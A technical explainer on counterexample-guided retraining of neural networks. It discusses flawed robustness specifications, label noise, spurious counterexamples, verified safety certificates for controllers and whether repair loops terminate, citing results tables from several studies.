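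The share may be higher for more robust models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that withstood AutoAttack on 73.71% of the test images at ε = 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the attack images for the other 2,629. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers, or one person with high confidence, chose the original label. By this test, 727 images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people made the same wrong prediction. The rest showed no clear object.

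About 11% of the 2,629 images misled both people and the model. This is the closest equivalent to the 5.7% in the table, but the comparison is loose because the networks and labelling rules differ. However, Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attacks on robust networks produce images that fool people more easily. This is plausible because once superficial changes no longer affect a model's output, an attack has to alter the object itself. If the finding holds, specification errors will make up a growing share of the remaining counterexamples as retraining succeeds.

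### When two regions overlap

Some specifications contradict each other. If two inputs x₁ and x₂, labelled cat and dog, are less than 2ε apart, their midpoint is less than ε from both, so one specification requires the label "cat" there and the other requires "dog". For example, if each input is a single number, with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, the regions are [−0.2, 0.2] and [0.1, 0.5], which overlap between 0.1 and 0.2. Any label a classifier gives in the overlap violates at least one of the specifications. Retraining on a counterexample to the cat specification only moves the failure to the dog specification, and the next round can move it back.

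A developer can look for such conflicts before running a verifier by measuring the distances between differently labelled samples. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports these distances for four image datasets. The last column is half the smallest distance.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Conflicts begin at ε of about |
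|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels, which conflict at any radius. The remaining samples don't conflict at the usual radii. But some MNIST experiments use ε = 0.4, as Tjeng and colleagues did for one network, and at least one pair of training images conflicts at that radius.

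The researchers also prove that if inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart, some classifier satisfies every specification at radius r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. Any point within r of a cat is at least r from every dog, so, ties aside, the nearest class is the right one.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, are more pessimistic. They spread each sample's label over its region and calculate how much the classes then overlap. On Moons, a synthetic dataset whose classes actually overlap, they find that no classifier can exceed 85.72% certified accuracy at ε = 0.15, and certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they put the limit at 67.49%.

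The CIFAR-10 figure is less convincing. Nobody knows the true distribution of such images, so Zhang and Sun estimate it by smoothing over the available samples, which may create overlap. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a classifier that withstood AutoAttack on 73.71% of images at four times the radius, where the limit should be even lower. Both figures could be right only if AutoAttack missed counterexamples for more than 6% of the test images. Zhang and Sun are right that labels are uncertain, since human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images.

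### Proofs of the wrong answer

A radius can be too large even when the data is well separated, because a region can cross the true boundary between classes where the dataset has no samples. Suppose the cat is still at 0 and ε is still 0.2, but the nearest dog in the data is at 1 and the true boundary is at 0.15. The two specifications no longer conflict, but a model can satisfy the cat's specification only by answering "cat" all the way to 0.2, which is wrong beyond 0.15. A verifier would prove the specification for that model and find a counterexample for a model that gets the boundary right.

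Researchers call it excessive invariance when a model keeps its answer although the true class has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs that exploit it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such inputs on MNIST. For each digit, their algorithm searched for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the digit to resemble it without leaving the ε-ball. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, 21% of the automated images and 26% of the handmade ones counted as changed. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37%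 and 88%.

The team then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the automatically generated images for that radius, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63%. On the handmade images, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proofs are mathematically correct, but for many of these images they guarantee an answer that people consider wrong.

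### What training on wrong labels does

Adversarial training gives every perturbed image the label of the original, so too large a radius teaches excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST models at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that models trained at larger radii agreed less with people on the changed digits. For digits changed at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had also reported that robust training makes classifiers more vulnerable to such changes.

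Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the labels directly in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated 500 images with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and retrained two MNIST networks on them. One version of the training set gave each image the label of the image it was generated from, and the other used the most common answer among ten people.

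| Network | Unaltered test images | PGD images | Handmade images with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary, retrained with algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary, retrained with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarially trained, retrained with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
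| Adversarially trained, retrained with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |

The algorithm's labels reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to below chance for ten digits. With human labels on the same images, its accuracy fell by only five percentage points, so the algorithm's labels caused most of the drop. This is an extreme case, and a retraining set with only a few wrong labels would presumably do much less harm. Correct labels alone didn't preserve robustness, since the adversarially trained network's accuracy on PGD images still fell from 88.9% to 52.1%. Training an ordinary network on both kinds of image at once worked better, with accuracies of 96.0%, 79.0% and 71.0% in the three columns.

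Labels can also be partly wrong. An attack may make a horse look somewhat like a dog, while the training label still gives "horse" a probability of 100%. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%. They replaced each label with a mixture of 80% softened predictions from an earlier adversarially trained model and 20% original label. With these labels, robust accuracy peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%.

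In a separate test, ordinary training on a fixed set of attacked images overfit at large radii, but training on images with much larger random noise did not. That supports the explanation, because random noise rarely makes one object resemble another. Softening the labels can help for other reasons too, so the gain from it doesn't show how many labels were wrong.

### Counterexamples that no real input produces

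The region a verifier searches can also contain points that no input can produce. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) verifies only the last, fully connected layers of an image classifier. It runs an image through the earlier layers and draws the region around the resulting features instead of the pixels. A counterexample is then a list of feature values that the last layers misclassify, and there may be no image with those features.

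To check whether a counterexample corresponds to an actual image, the tool undoes the pooling with a fixed rule, then looks for pixel values between 0 and 1 that satisfy the equations of the convolution. If there are none, it discards the counterexample as spurious. Xu and colleagues used the recovered images for retraining.

Neither result is conclusive. The tool tries only one way of undoing the pooling, so a failure doesn't prove that no suitable image exists. A recovered image may also have different features from the counterexample. Max pooling keeps the highest value in a small window, and the rule lowers every value above the target to the target. With values of 1, 1, 5 and 6 and a target of 4, this gives 1, 1, 4 and 4. With a target of 8, it changes nothing, so the maximum stays at 6. The developer therefore has to run the recovered image through the whole network and check its distance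 from the original, because the equations don't limit that distance. The same problem arises with regions around sentence embeddings, because many points in them don't correspond to any sentence.

A similar problem can arise in robotics when a learned model predicts the physics. Suppose a drone controlled by a neural network must stay within one metre of its path, and a second network, trained on flight logs, predicts the drone's next position from its current state and the controller's command. A verifier may find a starting state from which the predicted flight strays too far. If the logs contain nothing similar, the prediction could be wrong and the real drone might stay on course. Running the two networks again would only repeat the prediction, so confirming the violation requires a trustworthy physics simulator or a test flight. If the drone stays on course in that check, the prediction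 network needs correcting. The prediction network can also miss a violation that the real drone would commit.

### Correcting the specification

The simplest correction is to shrink the region. If each sample's radius is less than half the distance to the nearest sample with a different label, no two specifications in the dataset conflict. The radius can still be too large, as in the example with the true boundary at 0.15. Class separation is also a poor guide to the best training radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that overall accuracy was best at less than a fifth of the radius based on class separation for CIFAR-10, but at about twice that radius for two-dimensional data.

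Another option is to reshape the region by using a measure of distance closer to human perception. This might help because two changes of the same size can look very different. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, one change adds faint noise and the other replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. But they prove that a perfect measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, copying the label of the nearest labelled image would solve the classification task.

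A third option is to allow several labels. Afzal and colleagues changed the specification so that the model could give any label their set of classifiers accepted for the original image. On the MNIST network they had checked by hand, false positives fell from 79 to 22, while true positives rose from 616 to 660 and verified samples from 294 to 307. Most samples with a false counterexample therefore seem to have had a real one too, which the original search missed because it stopped at the first violation. After rejecting a false counterexample, a developer should resume the search before treating the sample as robust. Allowing too many labels, however, could hide real faults.

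Sending the counterexample to a person is slower but also provides a label for retraining. Suppose that the original image is a 0:

| Labels the person accepts for the counterexample | Model's answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Retrain with the label 0 |
| 6, or both 0 and 6 | 6 | Reject the counterexample and continue the search |
| 6 | 8 | Retrain with the label 6 |
| None | Any | Leave the image out of training |

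In the third row, the model has a real fault, but retraining with the original label would replace one wrong answer with another.

Restricting specifications to realistic inputs is more controversial, because an attacker can submit images that no camera would produce. Tramèr and colleagues define the goal of robust classification as agreement with people on every input that people can label, including "unnatural" ones that may never occur in ordinary data. By that standard, a model has a fault if it misclassifies a strangely speckled 0 that everyone still reads as a 0. If an attacker turns the 0 into a 6, the correct label becomes 6. Feature values that no image can produce are still not a threat if the attacker can only submit images. Where nobody is attacking the system, a developer can reasonably start with the counterexamples most likely to occur in use.

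## How are confirmed counterexamples fed back into training?

Once a counterexample has passed these checks, a developer can add it to the training data with its correct label and train the model a little further. The retrained model usually has other counterexamples, so the search has to start again. Counterexample-guided retraining repeats this cycle until the verifier returns a proof or the budget runs out:

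```
model  = ordinary training
buffer = empty
quiet  = 0

repeat until the budget runs out:
    found = attack(model), keeping only confirmed counterexamples
    if found is empty:
        quiet = quiet + 1
        if quiet has reached its limit:
            result = verify(model)
            if result is a proof:
                return model, verified
            if result is a confirmed counterexample:
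                found = {result}
            quiet = 0
    else:
        quiet = 0
    if found is not empty:
        add found to buffer
        train model on found + a sample of buffer + ordinary data

return model, not verified
```

The attack runs first because it takes little compute and can return hundreds of counterexamples at once. The verifier takes a lot of compute, so it runs only after the attack has found none for several rounds in a row. After just one such round, the attack may have missed counterexamples by chance, and verification would probably fail.

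Most of the evidence for this loop comes from control problems, where one specification covers every state of a machine and a single proof ends the loop. A classifier has a separate specification for each sample, so one verify(model) step can require thousands of calls to the verifier.

### Origins of the loop

The idea of feeding counterexamples back comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) alternates between a synthesiser, which proposes a program that works on a short list of inputs, and a verifier, which looks for an input on which the program fails. Each failing input is added to the list. Suppose the task is to find a whole number k such that x + k ≥ 0 for every whole number x from −5 to 5. If the list starts with only x = 0, the synthesiser proposes k = 0. If the verifier returns −2, the next proposal is k =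 2. If it then returns −5, the next proposal is k = 5, which passes. If the verifier had returned −5 first, the loop would have needed one fewer proposal.

Better counterexamples can therefore reduce the number of rounds, but they may not extend what the loop can achieve. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) proves that a loop can synthesise exactly the same programs whether its verifier always returns the smallest counterexample or an arbitrary one. A synthesiser's next proposal handles every input on the list, but a training step only reduces a neural network's error on those inputs, so the network can fail again on a counterexample it once got right.

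*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applied the scheme to an object detector for self-driving cars. The software chooses 14 settings for a road scene, such as the background, the positions of the cars and the brightness, and then renders it. If the detector does badly on the image, the image goes into the training set. Because the renderer places the cars, every image comes with correct labels.

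On ordinary rendered scenes, the detector started with 98% precision (the share of its detections that are right) and 98% recall (the share of cars it finds). On a set of counterexamples, its precision was 62% and its recall was 74%. Adding 750 counterexamples to the 1,500 training images raised both by about 14 percentage points on average over several counterexample sets, while the usual crops, flips and blurs raised them by less than 5. The search for counterexamples used only sampling, without a verifier.

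In control, the loop does end in a proof. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. If all this holds throughout a region, the controller is certain to bring the system to the target from any state in a known part of that region. The training loss adds up the violations:

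L = average over sampled states of [ max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) ] + V(0)²

Here V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The solver dReal then searches the whole region, except for a tiny ball around the target, for states that violate the conditions. Any such states are added to the training set. If there are none, the controller is proved stable.

This loss depends only on the state, so a counterexample needs no label. Because dReal works to a small numerical tolerance, it sometimes returns spurious counterexamples. Chang and colleagues train on those too, since an extra sample can't make the final proof wrong. But in image classification, Rauter and colleagues found that a counterexample with the wrong label can seriously harm training.

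### Attack, sampler or verifier

Of the sources of counterexamples, only the verifier can find every violation, but training is slow when all the counterexamples come from it. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, trained controllers on counterexamples from both PGD and an exact solver, then repeated two of the experiments with only the solver.

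| System | | PGD and solver | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Time | 8 s | over 300 s |
| | Successful runs | 100% | 80% |
| Path tracking | Time | 10–14 s | over 550 s |
| | Successful runs | 100% | 10% |

The runs that used only the solver also gave smaller regions in which the controller was provably stable. A solver typically stops at the first violation, so each call takes a lot of computation but adds very little training data.

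Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, instead trained only on counterexamples from PGD and ran α,β-CROWN after training. On their hardest system, a simulated drone with a distance sensor, verification took 8.9 hours, too long to repeat in every training round. They conclude that counterexamples found with little compute are enough to guide training.

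That conclusion needs qualifying because the team also changed the specification. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box around the target, while the new one requires this only inside the region claimed to be stable. Under the old requirement, PGD kept finding violations on the drone throughout training, so part of the success is due to the more sensible specification. If the final verification fails, the method also shrinks the claimed region until a proof succeeds. This is possible for a stability claim but has no equivalent for a classifier with a fixed ε.

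The spread of the counterexamples also affects how much retraining helps. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit that includes the scheme of Dreossi and colleagues, has some samplers that cover the scene settings evenly and others that concentrate on known failures. In the object detection experiments, counterexamples from an evenly spread sequence raised precision by 16 percentage points and recall by 15. Counterexamples from a sampler that concentrates on failures also raised precision by 16 points, but raised recall by only 6.

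### What goes into each update

Training only on the newest counterexamples is risky, and training on all of them gets slower every round. Wu and colleagues therefore assemble each update from three sources:

- a fixed number of states drawn from a buffer, which starts with random states and collects every counterexample from PGD
- the counterexamples that PGD has just found
- every counterexample the solver has ever returned

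The random states keep the network from becoming distorted in parts of the region without counterexamples. Every update includes the solver's counterexamples because they mark places that PGD missed and are few enough to keep. Zhou and colleagues needed a similar memory of earlier perturbations to build SoundnessBench. Recent work such as *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) still uses buffers.

For image models, ordinary training data takes the place of the random states. Xu and colleagues retrained their MNIST network on 10,000 images, including 300 counterexamples recovered from the verifier's output, 100 each for the digits 1, 3 and 6. Accuracy on another 300 such counterexamples rose from 0% to 99.65%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell slightly, from 94.98% to 94.89%. The initial accuracy was 0% because every image was a counterexample to the old network. The test counterexamples also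 came from the same procedure and the same three digits as those used in training, so the network may have learned to handle little beyond this one kind of distortion.

Dreossi and colleagues tested adding counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training set. The 17% mix did best after the first and third rounds, and the 50% mix did best after the second. Precision and recall on the original test set stayed at 98% or above for every mix. Finding enough counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers gave up on the fourth after more than 50 hours. They took the longer search times as informal evidence that the detector had improved.

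### The loss

A classifier can train on counterexamples with the same loss as in adversarial training. An alternative is a hinge, which stops pushing at a chosen margin, like the cap in SoundnessBench. Wu and colleagues use one for the condition that V must fall from each state x to the next state x⁺:

L₁ = max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + η)

Once V falls by at least η, the loss is zero, and the state no longer influences training unless the network starts to fail there again. A positive η also leaves some room for rounding errors.

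*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes a training method that doesn't store counterexamples. For every update, it calls an exact solver to find the worst violation, then adjusts the network to reduce that violation directly.

### When the verifier has no answer

A timeout provides no input to train on. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) continue training after a timeout. In their pseudocode, an inconclusive answer doesn't reset the count of quiet rounds, so the next quiet round calls the verifier again. If the search has found nothing in the meantime, the network hasn't changed and the verifier gets the same problem. A longer time limit or a second verifier would make more sense at that point.

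When a counterexample is spurious, the verifier can refine its approximation, as in CEGAR, without changing the network. Wu and colleagues' solver bounds the nonlinear equations of motion above and below with linear functions in each region of the state space, and splits a region when a counterexample there is spurious.

A third possibility is to prepare for timeouts by training a network that is easy to verify in the first place.

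### Certificates for safe control

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for training safety certificates that feeds confirmed counterexamples back into training. A certificate here is a small network V that marks the states from which a given controller stays safe forever. A state x is marked if V(x) ≤ 0. A simple program can use the certificate to supervise any other controller. The program allows an action if the next state is still marked, and otherwise hands over to the controller that the certificate was made for.

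Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that nothing has gone wrong yet at state x, and let x⁺ be the state that the controller produces one step later. The verifier has to prove two conditions for every state:

- constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0
- forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x⁺) ≤ 0

Forward invariance and constraint satisfaction are conditions about single steps, but together they are enough to guarantee safety for all time. For example, a car that is five metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 30 metres per second hasn't crashed yet, so h is still negative, but it is going to crash. If a faulty certificate marks this state as safe, the car must either go from a marked state to an unmarked one before the crash, which violates forward invariance, or hit the wall while still in a marked state, which violates constraint satisfaction.

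Training has three stages. Pre-training fits V to an equation that the ideal certificate would satisfy. The result is usually wrong in many places, so the second stage searches for counterexamples in batches of 1,000 starting points and trains on any it finds. Once the search stops finding them, an exact solver checks V. If the solver finds a counterexample, training returns to the second stage.

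#### Searching along the boundary

The attack looks for violations of forward invariance by maximizing V(x⁺) over marked states. The states with the highest values lie near the boundary of the marked region, where ordinary PGD gets stuck. Because x⁺ is close to x, V(x⁺) and V(x) rise in nearly the same direction. Any move that raises V(x⁺) therefore tends to leave the marked region, and the search shortens its steps until it barely moves.

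Yang, Hu and colleagues also change the search direction. Each time a step would leave the region, their method shortens the step by 20% and halves the weight of the original direction, shifting that weight to a direction along the boundary. On Cart Pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, this cut the time for the second and third stages from 4,590 to 83 seconds. On Robot Arm, where a three-jointed arm must not hit a wall, the new search produced a verified certificate after about 25,000 training steps, while the ordinary search had not produced one after 100,000.

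#### Keeping the safe region from shrinking

Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the marked region. For a violation of forward invariance, the loss is the average of

V(x⁺) − V(x)

Training can lower this by reducing V(x⁺), so that the next state also counts as safe, or by raising V(x), so that the certificate no longer marks x as safe. The second option is always available, and a certificate that marks no state as safe satisfies both conditions, so the loop can end with a certificate that is valid but useless.

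The remedy is to look for unmarked states that satisfy the constraint and lead to a marked state in one step. Adding such a state to a valid region keeps the region valid, because the controller moves from that state into the region, where it stays safe. The training loss therefore includes a term that lowers V at these states. The region isn't yet valid during training, so this can occasionally add an unsafe state, but the verifier still checks the final result. An older remedy lowers V at random states, which is more likely to add unsafe ones.

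#### Making the proof easier

The third technique reduces the number of ReLU units that the solver has to split. During pre-training, it adds a little noise to each state and increases the loss when the noise switches a unit on or off. This leaves about a fifth as many linear pieces in the networks that predict motion and a quarter as many in the certificates.

With this term, the final proof on Unicycle, a steering task with an obstacle, took 12 seconds instead of 2,598. On Quadrotor, a simple drone, the proof took 3 seconds with the term, while the run without it hit a two-hour limit. Verification with ordinary weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, was somewhat faster on Cart Pole and the two simplest tasks but up to about 50 times slower on others.

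#### Results on nine tasks

The team's benchmark, Cersyve-9, has nine control tasks, each with two to six numbers per state. The method produced a verified certificate for every task. In the table, "safe states marked" is the share of truly safe states that the certificate marks as safe, estimated by running the controller for 100 steps from randomly chosen states.

| Task | Numbers per state | Training after pre-training | Verifier calls | Final proof | Safe states marked | Same, without the term against shrinkage |
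|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2 | 29 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 94.0% | 89.7% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 1 | 3.9 s | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 1 | 11.6 s | 91.1% | 67.1% |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 185 s | 4 | 1.4 s | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 1 | 2.9 s | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 83 s | 1 | 171.5 s | 40.4% | 1.4% |
| Point Mass | 4 | 322 s | 4 | 48.2 s | 59.4% | 18.0% |
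| Robot Dog | 5 | 334 s | 2 | 311.9 s | 87.2% | 65.9% |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 854 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 40.3% | 0.0% |

Without the term against shrinkage, the Robot Arm certificate passed verification even though it marked essentially no states. A developer who checked only the verifier's result would have counted it as a success.

The fourth column shows how much the attack and the verifier each contributed. On five of the nine tasks, the attack removed every counterexample, and the first verifier call returned a proof. On the other four, the attack stopped finding counterexamples while the certificates were still wrong, and correcting them took 21 failed verifier calls in total. On Robot Arm, the marked region shrank quickly at first, while the attack was finding many counterexamples. After about 10,000 training steps, nearly all new counterexamples came from the verifier, and the size of the region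 hardly changed.

For tasks with nonlinear physics, the verifier checked the certificate against a network that predicts the motion, so the proof may not hold for the real machine, as with the drone in the previous section.

The team also lists ways in which the loop can break down. The third column below matches each with the most relevant technique.

| What happens | Likely cause | What to change |
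|---|---|---|
| The attack keeps finding counterexamples | Inefficient search, or the network forgets earlier corrections | The search method or the buffer |
| The attack finds nothing, but verification keeps failing | The attack misses counterexamples that exist | The attack |
| The verifier runs out of time | The network has too many linear pieces | The pre-training loss |
| The marked region disappears | Training withdraws claims about safe states | The term against shrinkage |

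### Training on unsafe regions

A single counterexample shows that a model fails at one point, but not how far the failure extends. To learn more from counterexamples, Dreossi and colleagues looked for patterns in a detector's failures, found that particular car models and crowded backgrounds recurred, and drew new scenes from those settings. Of 10,000 scenes, 329 were counterexamples, compared with 103 under uniform sampling. Retraining on 250 images found this way improved the detector about as much as retraining on 750 images from the other methods.

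Clement and colleagues do something similar for safety certificates. In place of PGD, they use the following steps:

1. Sample states at random and check whether each violates one of the two conditions.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the violations. Each tree divides the state space into boxes.
3. Keep the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating, until together they cover a chosen share of all violating states with high confidence.
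4. Draw states from these boxes, check each one against the conditions and train only on the real violations.
5. If there are too few, try small changes to states already known to violate the conditions.

The boxes don't have to be accurate, because step 4 discards any state that turns out not to be a counterexample. They come from sampling, not from the verifier, which still runs only when the search stops finding counterexamples.

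The table compares this with the PGD-based method of Yang, Hu and colleagues on four Cersyve tasks and a new task, RoboRacer, in which a small racing car must avoid obstacles. It gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Task | Safe states marked, PGD | Safe states marked, regions | Total time, PGD | Total time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9 ± 0.2% | 97.4 ± 0.4% | 219 ± 39 s | 108 ± 32 s |
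| Unicycle | 94.3 ± 1.2% | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 5,793 ± 6,569 s | 1,287 ± 823 s |
| Cart Pole | 45.9 ± 4.7% | 45.0 ± 4.8% | 8,326 ± 1,897 s | 1,970 ± 1,058 s |
| Robot Arm | 49.0 ± 8.3% | 69.9 ± 2.2% | 7,955 ± 10,340 s | 1,732 ± 404 s |
| RoboRacer | none verified | 61.6 ± 10.5% | timeout | 1,729 ± 21 s |

The larger region on Robot Arm is the most convincing result. With three runs each, the means and standard deviations imply that every run of the new method marked more states as safe than every run of the old one.

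The time saved on Robot Arm is much less certain. A mean of 7,955 seconds with a standard deviation of 10,340 means that one PGD run took more than 19,000 seconds, while the other two averaged at most about 2,100, not far from the new method's 1,732. Unicycle shows the same pattern. Cart Pole is better evidence of a speed-up, because the new method's slowest run was faster than the fastest PGD run. The marked region was slightly smaller there, but by less than a percentage point, well within the spread. Clement and colleagues attribute the difference to the task's curved boundaries, which boxes fit poorly.

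Tuning also complicates the comparison, because the researchers tuned both methods for a large marked region and few verifier calls, without regard to total time. Yang, Hu and colleagues, using their original settings and different hardware, had finished Robot Arm in about 860 seconds. That was faster than either average in the table, but with only 40.3% of the safe states marked. The meaning of the timeout on RoboRacer is also unclear, because the stated limit was 150 minutes (9,000 seconds), but at least one PGD run on Robot Arm took more than twice that.

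One experiment replaced the boxes with uniform sampling from the whole state space. On Pendulum, training still produced a verified certificate, but it took 1,934 rounds on average instead of 1,563. On Robot Arm, uniform sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000 rounds, while training with the boxes took about 2,100. Knowing roughly where the failures are therefore helps a good deal once the state has six dimensions.

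### Verifier counterexamples compared with attack counterexamples

None of these experiments trained otherwise identical networks on equal numbers of counterexamples from a verifier and from an attack, so they can't show which kind improves a model more. They do show that retraining only on the verifier's counterexamples is slow, and that an attack can stop finding counterexamples while a model still has faults. It makes sense to get nearly all the training data from searches that take little compute and save the verifier for what they miss. The gains on Robot Arm came from a better search of this kind, so improving the attack may help more than calling the verifier more often.

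The case is weaker for image classifiers. The certificates that Clement and colleagues trained take two to six numbers as input and, in most experiments, have two hidden layers of 32 units. Halving the range of every input gives 64 boxes for Robot Arm and about 10⁹²⁵ for a small colour image. Random samples also rarely hit a counterexample in so many dimensions, so the decision trees would have few violations to learn from.

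The verifier would also take much longer than PGD. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and at 100 seconds each, one pass over them could take up to 58 days. Adversarial training already uses PGD to attack every image in every pass.

Classifiers also differ from certificates in having to generalise. A certificate's specification covers every state it will ever be applied to, so a proof at the end of training is sufficient. A classifier has to handle new images, each with its own region, so certified accuracy on test images could still be low even if the loop verified every training image. The loop also needs a correct label for each counterexample, which a certificate's two conditions supply automatically. Shrinkage is less of a worry for classifiers. A model that labels every image a cat has no counterexamples around pictures of cats, but ordinary training on the other classes prevents the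 model from doing this.

The object detector of Dreossi and colleagues takes images with many thousands of pixels, but the search covered only 14 scene settings. This suggests that where a few settings can describe the changes that matter, such as lighting or object position, a developer can search for whole regions of failure much as in the control tasks. For changes to individual pixels, it makes more sense to rely on adversarial training and add verifier counterexamples only for samples that withstand strong attacks, keeping those counterexamples in the buffer as Wu and colleagues do.

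## Does the retraining loop end, and does the repair hold?

Counterexample-guided retraining ended in a proof on all nine Cersyve tasks, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. Each update can create new counterexamples, so even after a week of retraining, a developer can't tell whether the loop is about to finish or will run forever. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) investigated which kinds of model guarantee that the loop will end.

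### Repair as an optimisation problem

To repair a model means to change its parameters θ until it satisfies a specification that it used to violate, while it still does its job well. As an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region

Here s measures how well the output meets the specification (for a classifier, s can be the margin), and J is a cost such as the training loss or the distance from the old parameters. There is one constraint per input, so there are infinitely many. The loop replaces this with a series of finite problems:

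1. Find the θ with the lowest J that satisfies the constraint at every stored counterexample.
2. Find the input in the region at which the new model violates the specification most. If there is none, stop. Otherwise store it and return to step 1.

If the loop stops, its result is optimal. The final θ satisfies every constraint and has the lowest J of all parameters that satisfy the stored ones, so no other valid θ can have a lower J. Whether the loop stops depends on the model and the region:

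| Model | Specification | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, such as linear regression | Linear, over a bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU unit | Linear, over a box | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded region | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded region | No |
| Any, with a verifier that returns arbitrary counterexamples | Any | No |

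For linear models, the loop must end because the worst violation always lies at a corner of the region, and there are finitely many corners. Once a corner is in the store, every later model satisfies the constraint there, so each corner can come up only once. This argument fails for neural networks, because the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and can move with every update. Whether the loop ends for neural networks on bounded regions is still open, and this case matters most in practice because robustness specifications have bounded regions.

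### A loop that runs away

The proof for unbounded regions rests on a small example with one parameter θ and one input x, which can be any real number. The specification is

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every x

and the cost is J = ReLU(−θ). Setting θ = −1 solves the problem, because the second term is then 1 everywhere. But this solution has a cost of 1, while every θ of zero or more costs nothing, so the loop prefers those as long as the stored counterexamples allow it:

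- With θ = 0, the left side is 0 at every x ≥ 0. Suppose the verifier returns x = 0.
- The stored input now requires θ ≥ 1, so the loop picks θ = 1. The left side is 0 at every x ≥ 1, and the verifier returns x = 1.
- The loop picks θ = 2, the verifier returns x = 2, and so on.

Every stored counterexample stays corrected, yet θ moves further from −1 in each round. The example depends on x being unbounded. If x could not exceed 10, the loop would end once θ reached 11. Boetius and colleagues derive their general result from a network with two parameters that contains this one as a special case. Some runs on the larger network end, but they are not guaranteed to. Gradient training would get stuck even sooner, because the left side is flat where the violation is worst, so the gradient there doesn't show how to change θ.

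### When the violation moves to the next input

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which can keep the retraining loop from ending. Suppose we want the smallest |θ| for which θ − x ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The solution is θ = 1. A verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1, and one update finishes the repair. A verifier that stops early could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on, each time just above the current θ. Each update raises θ only far enough to correct the latest counterexample, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

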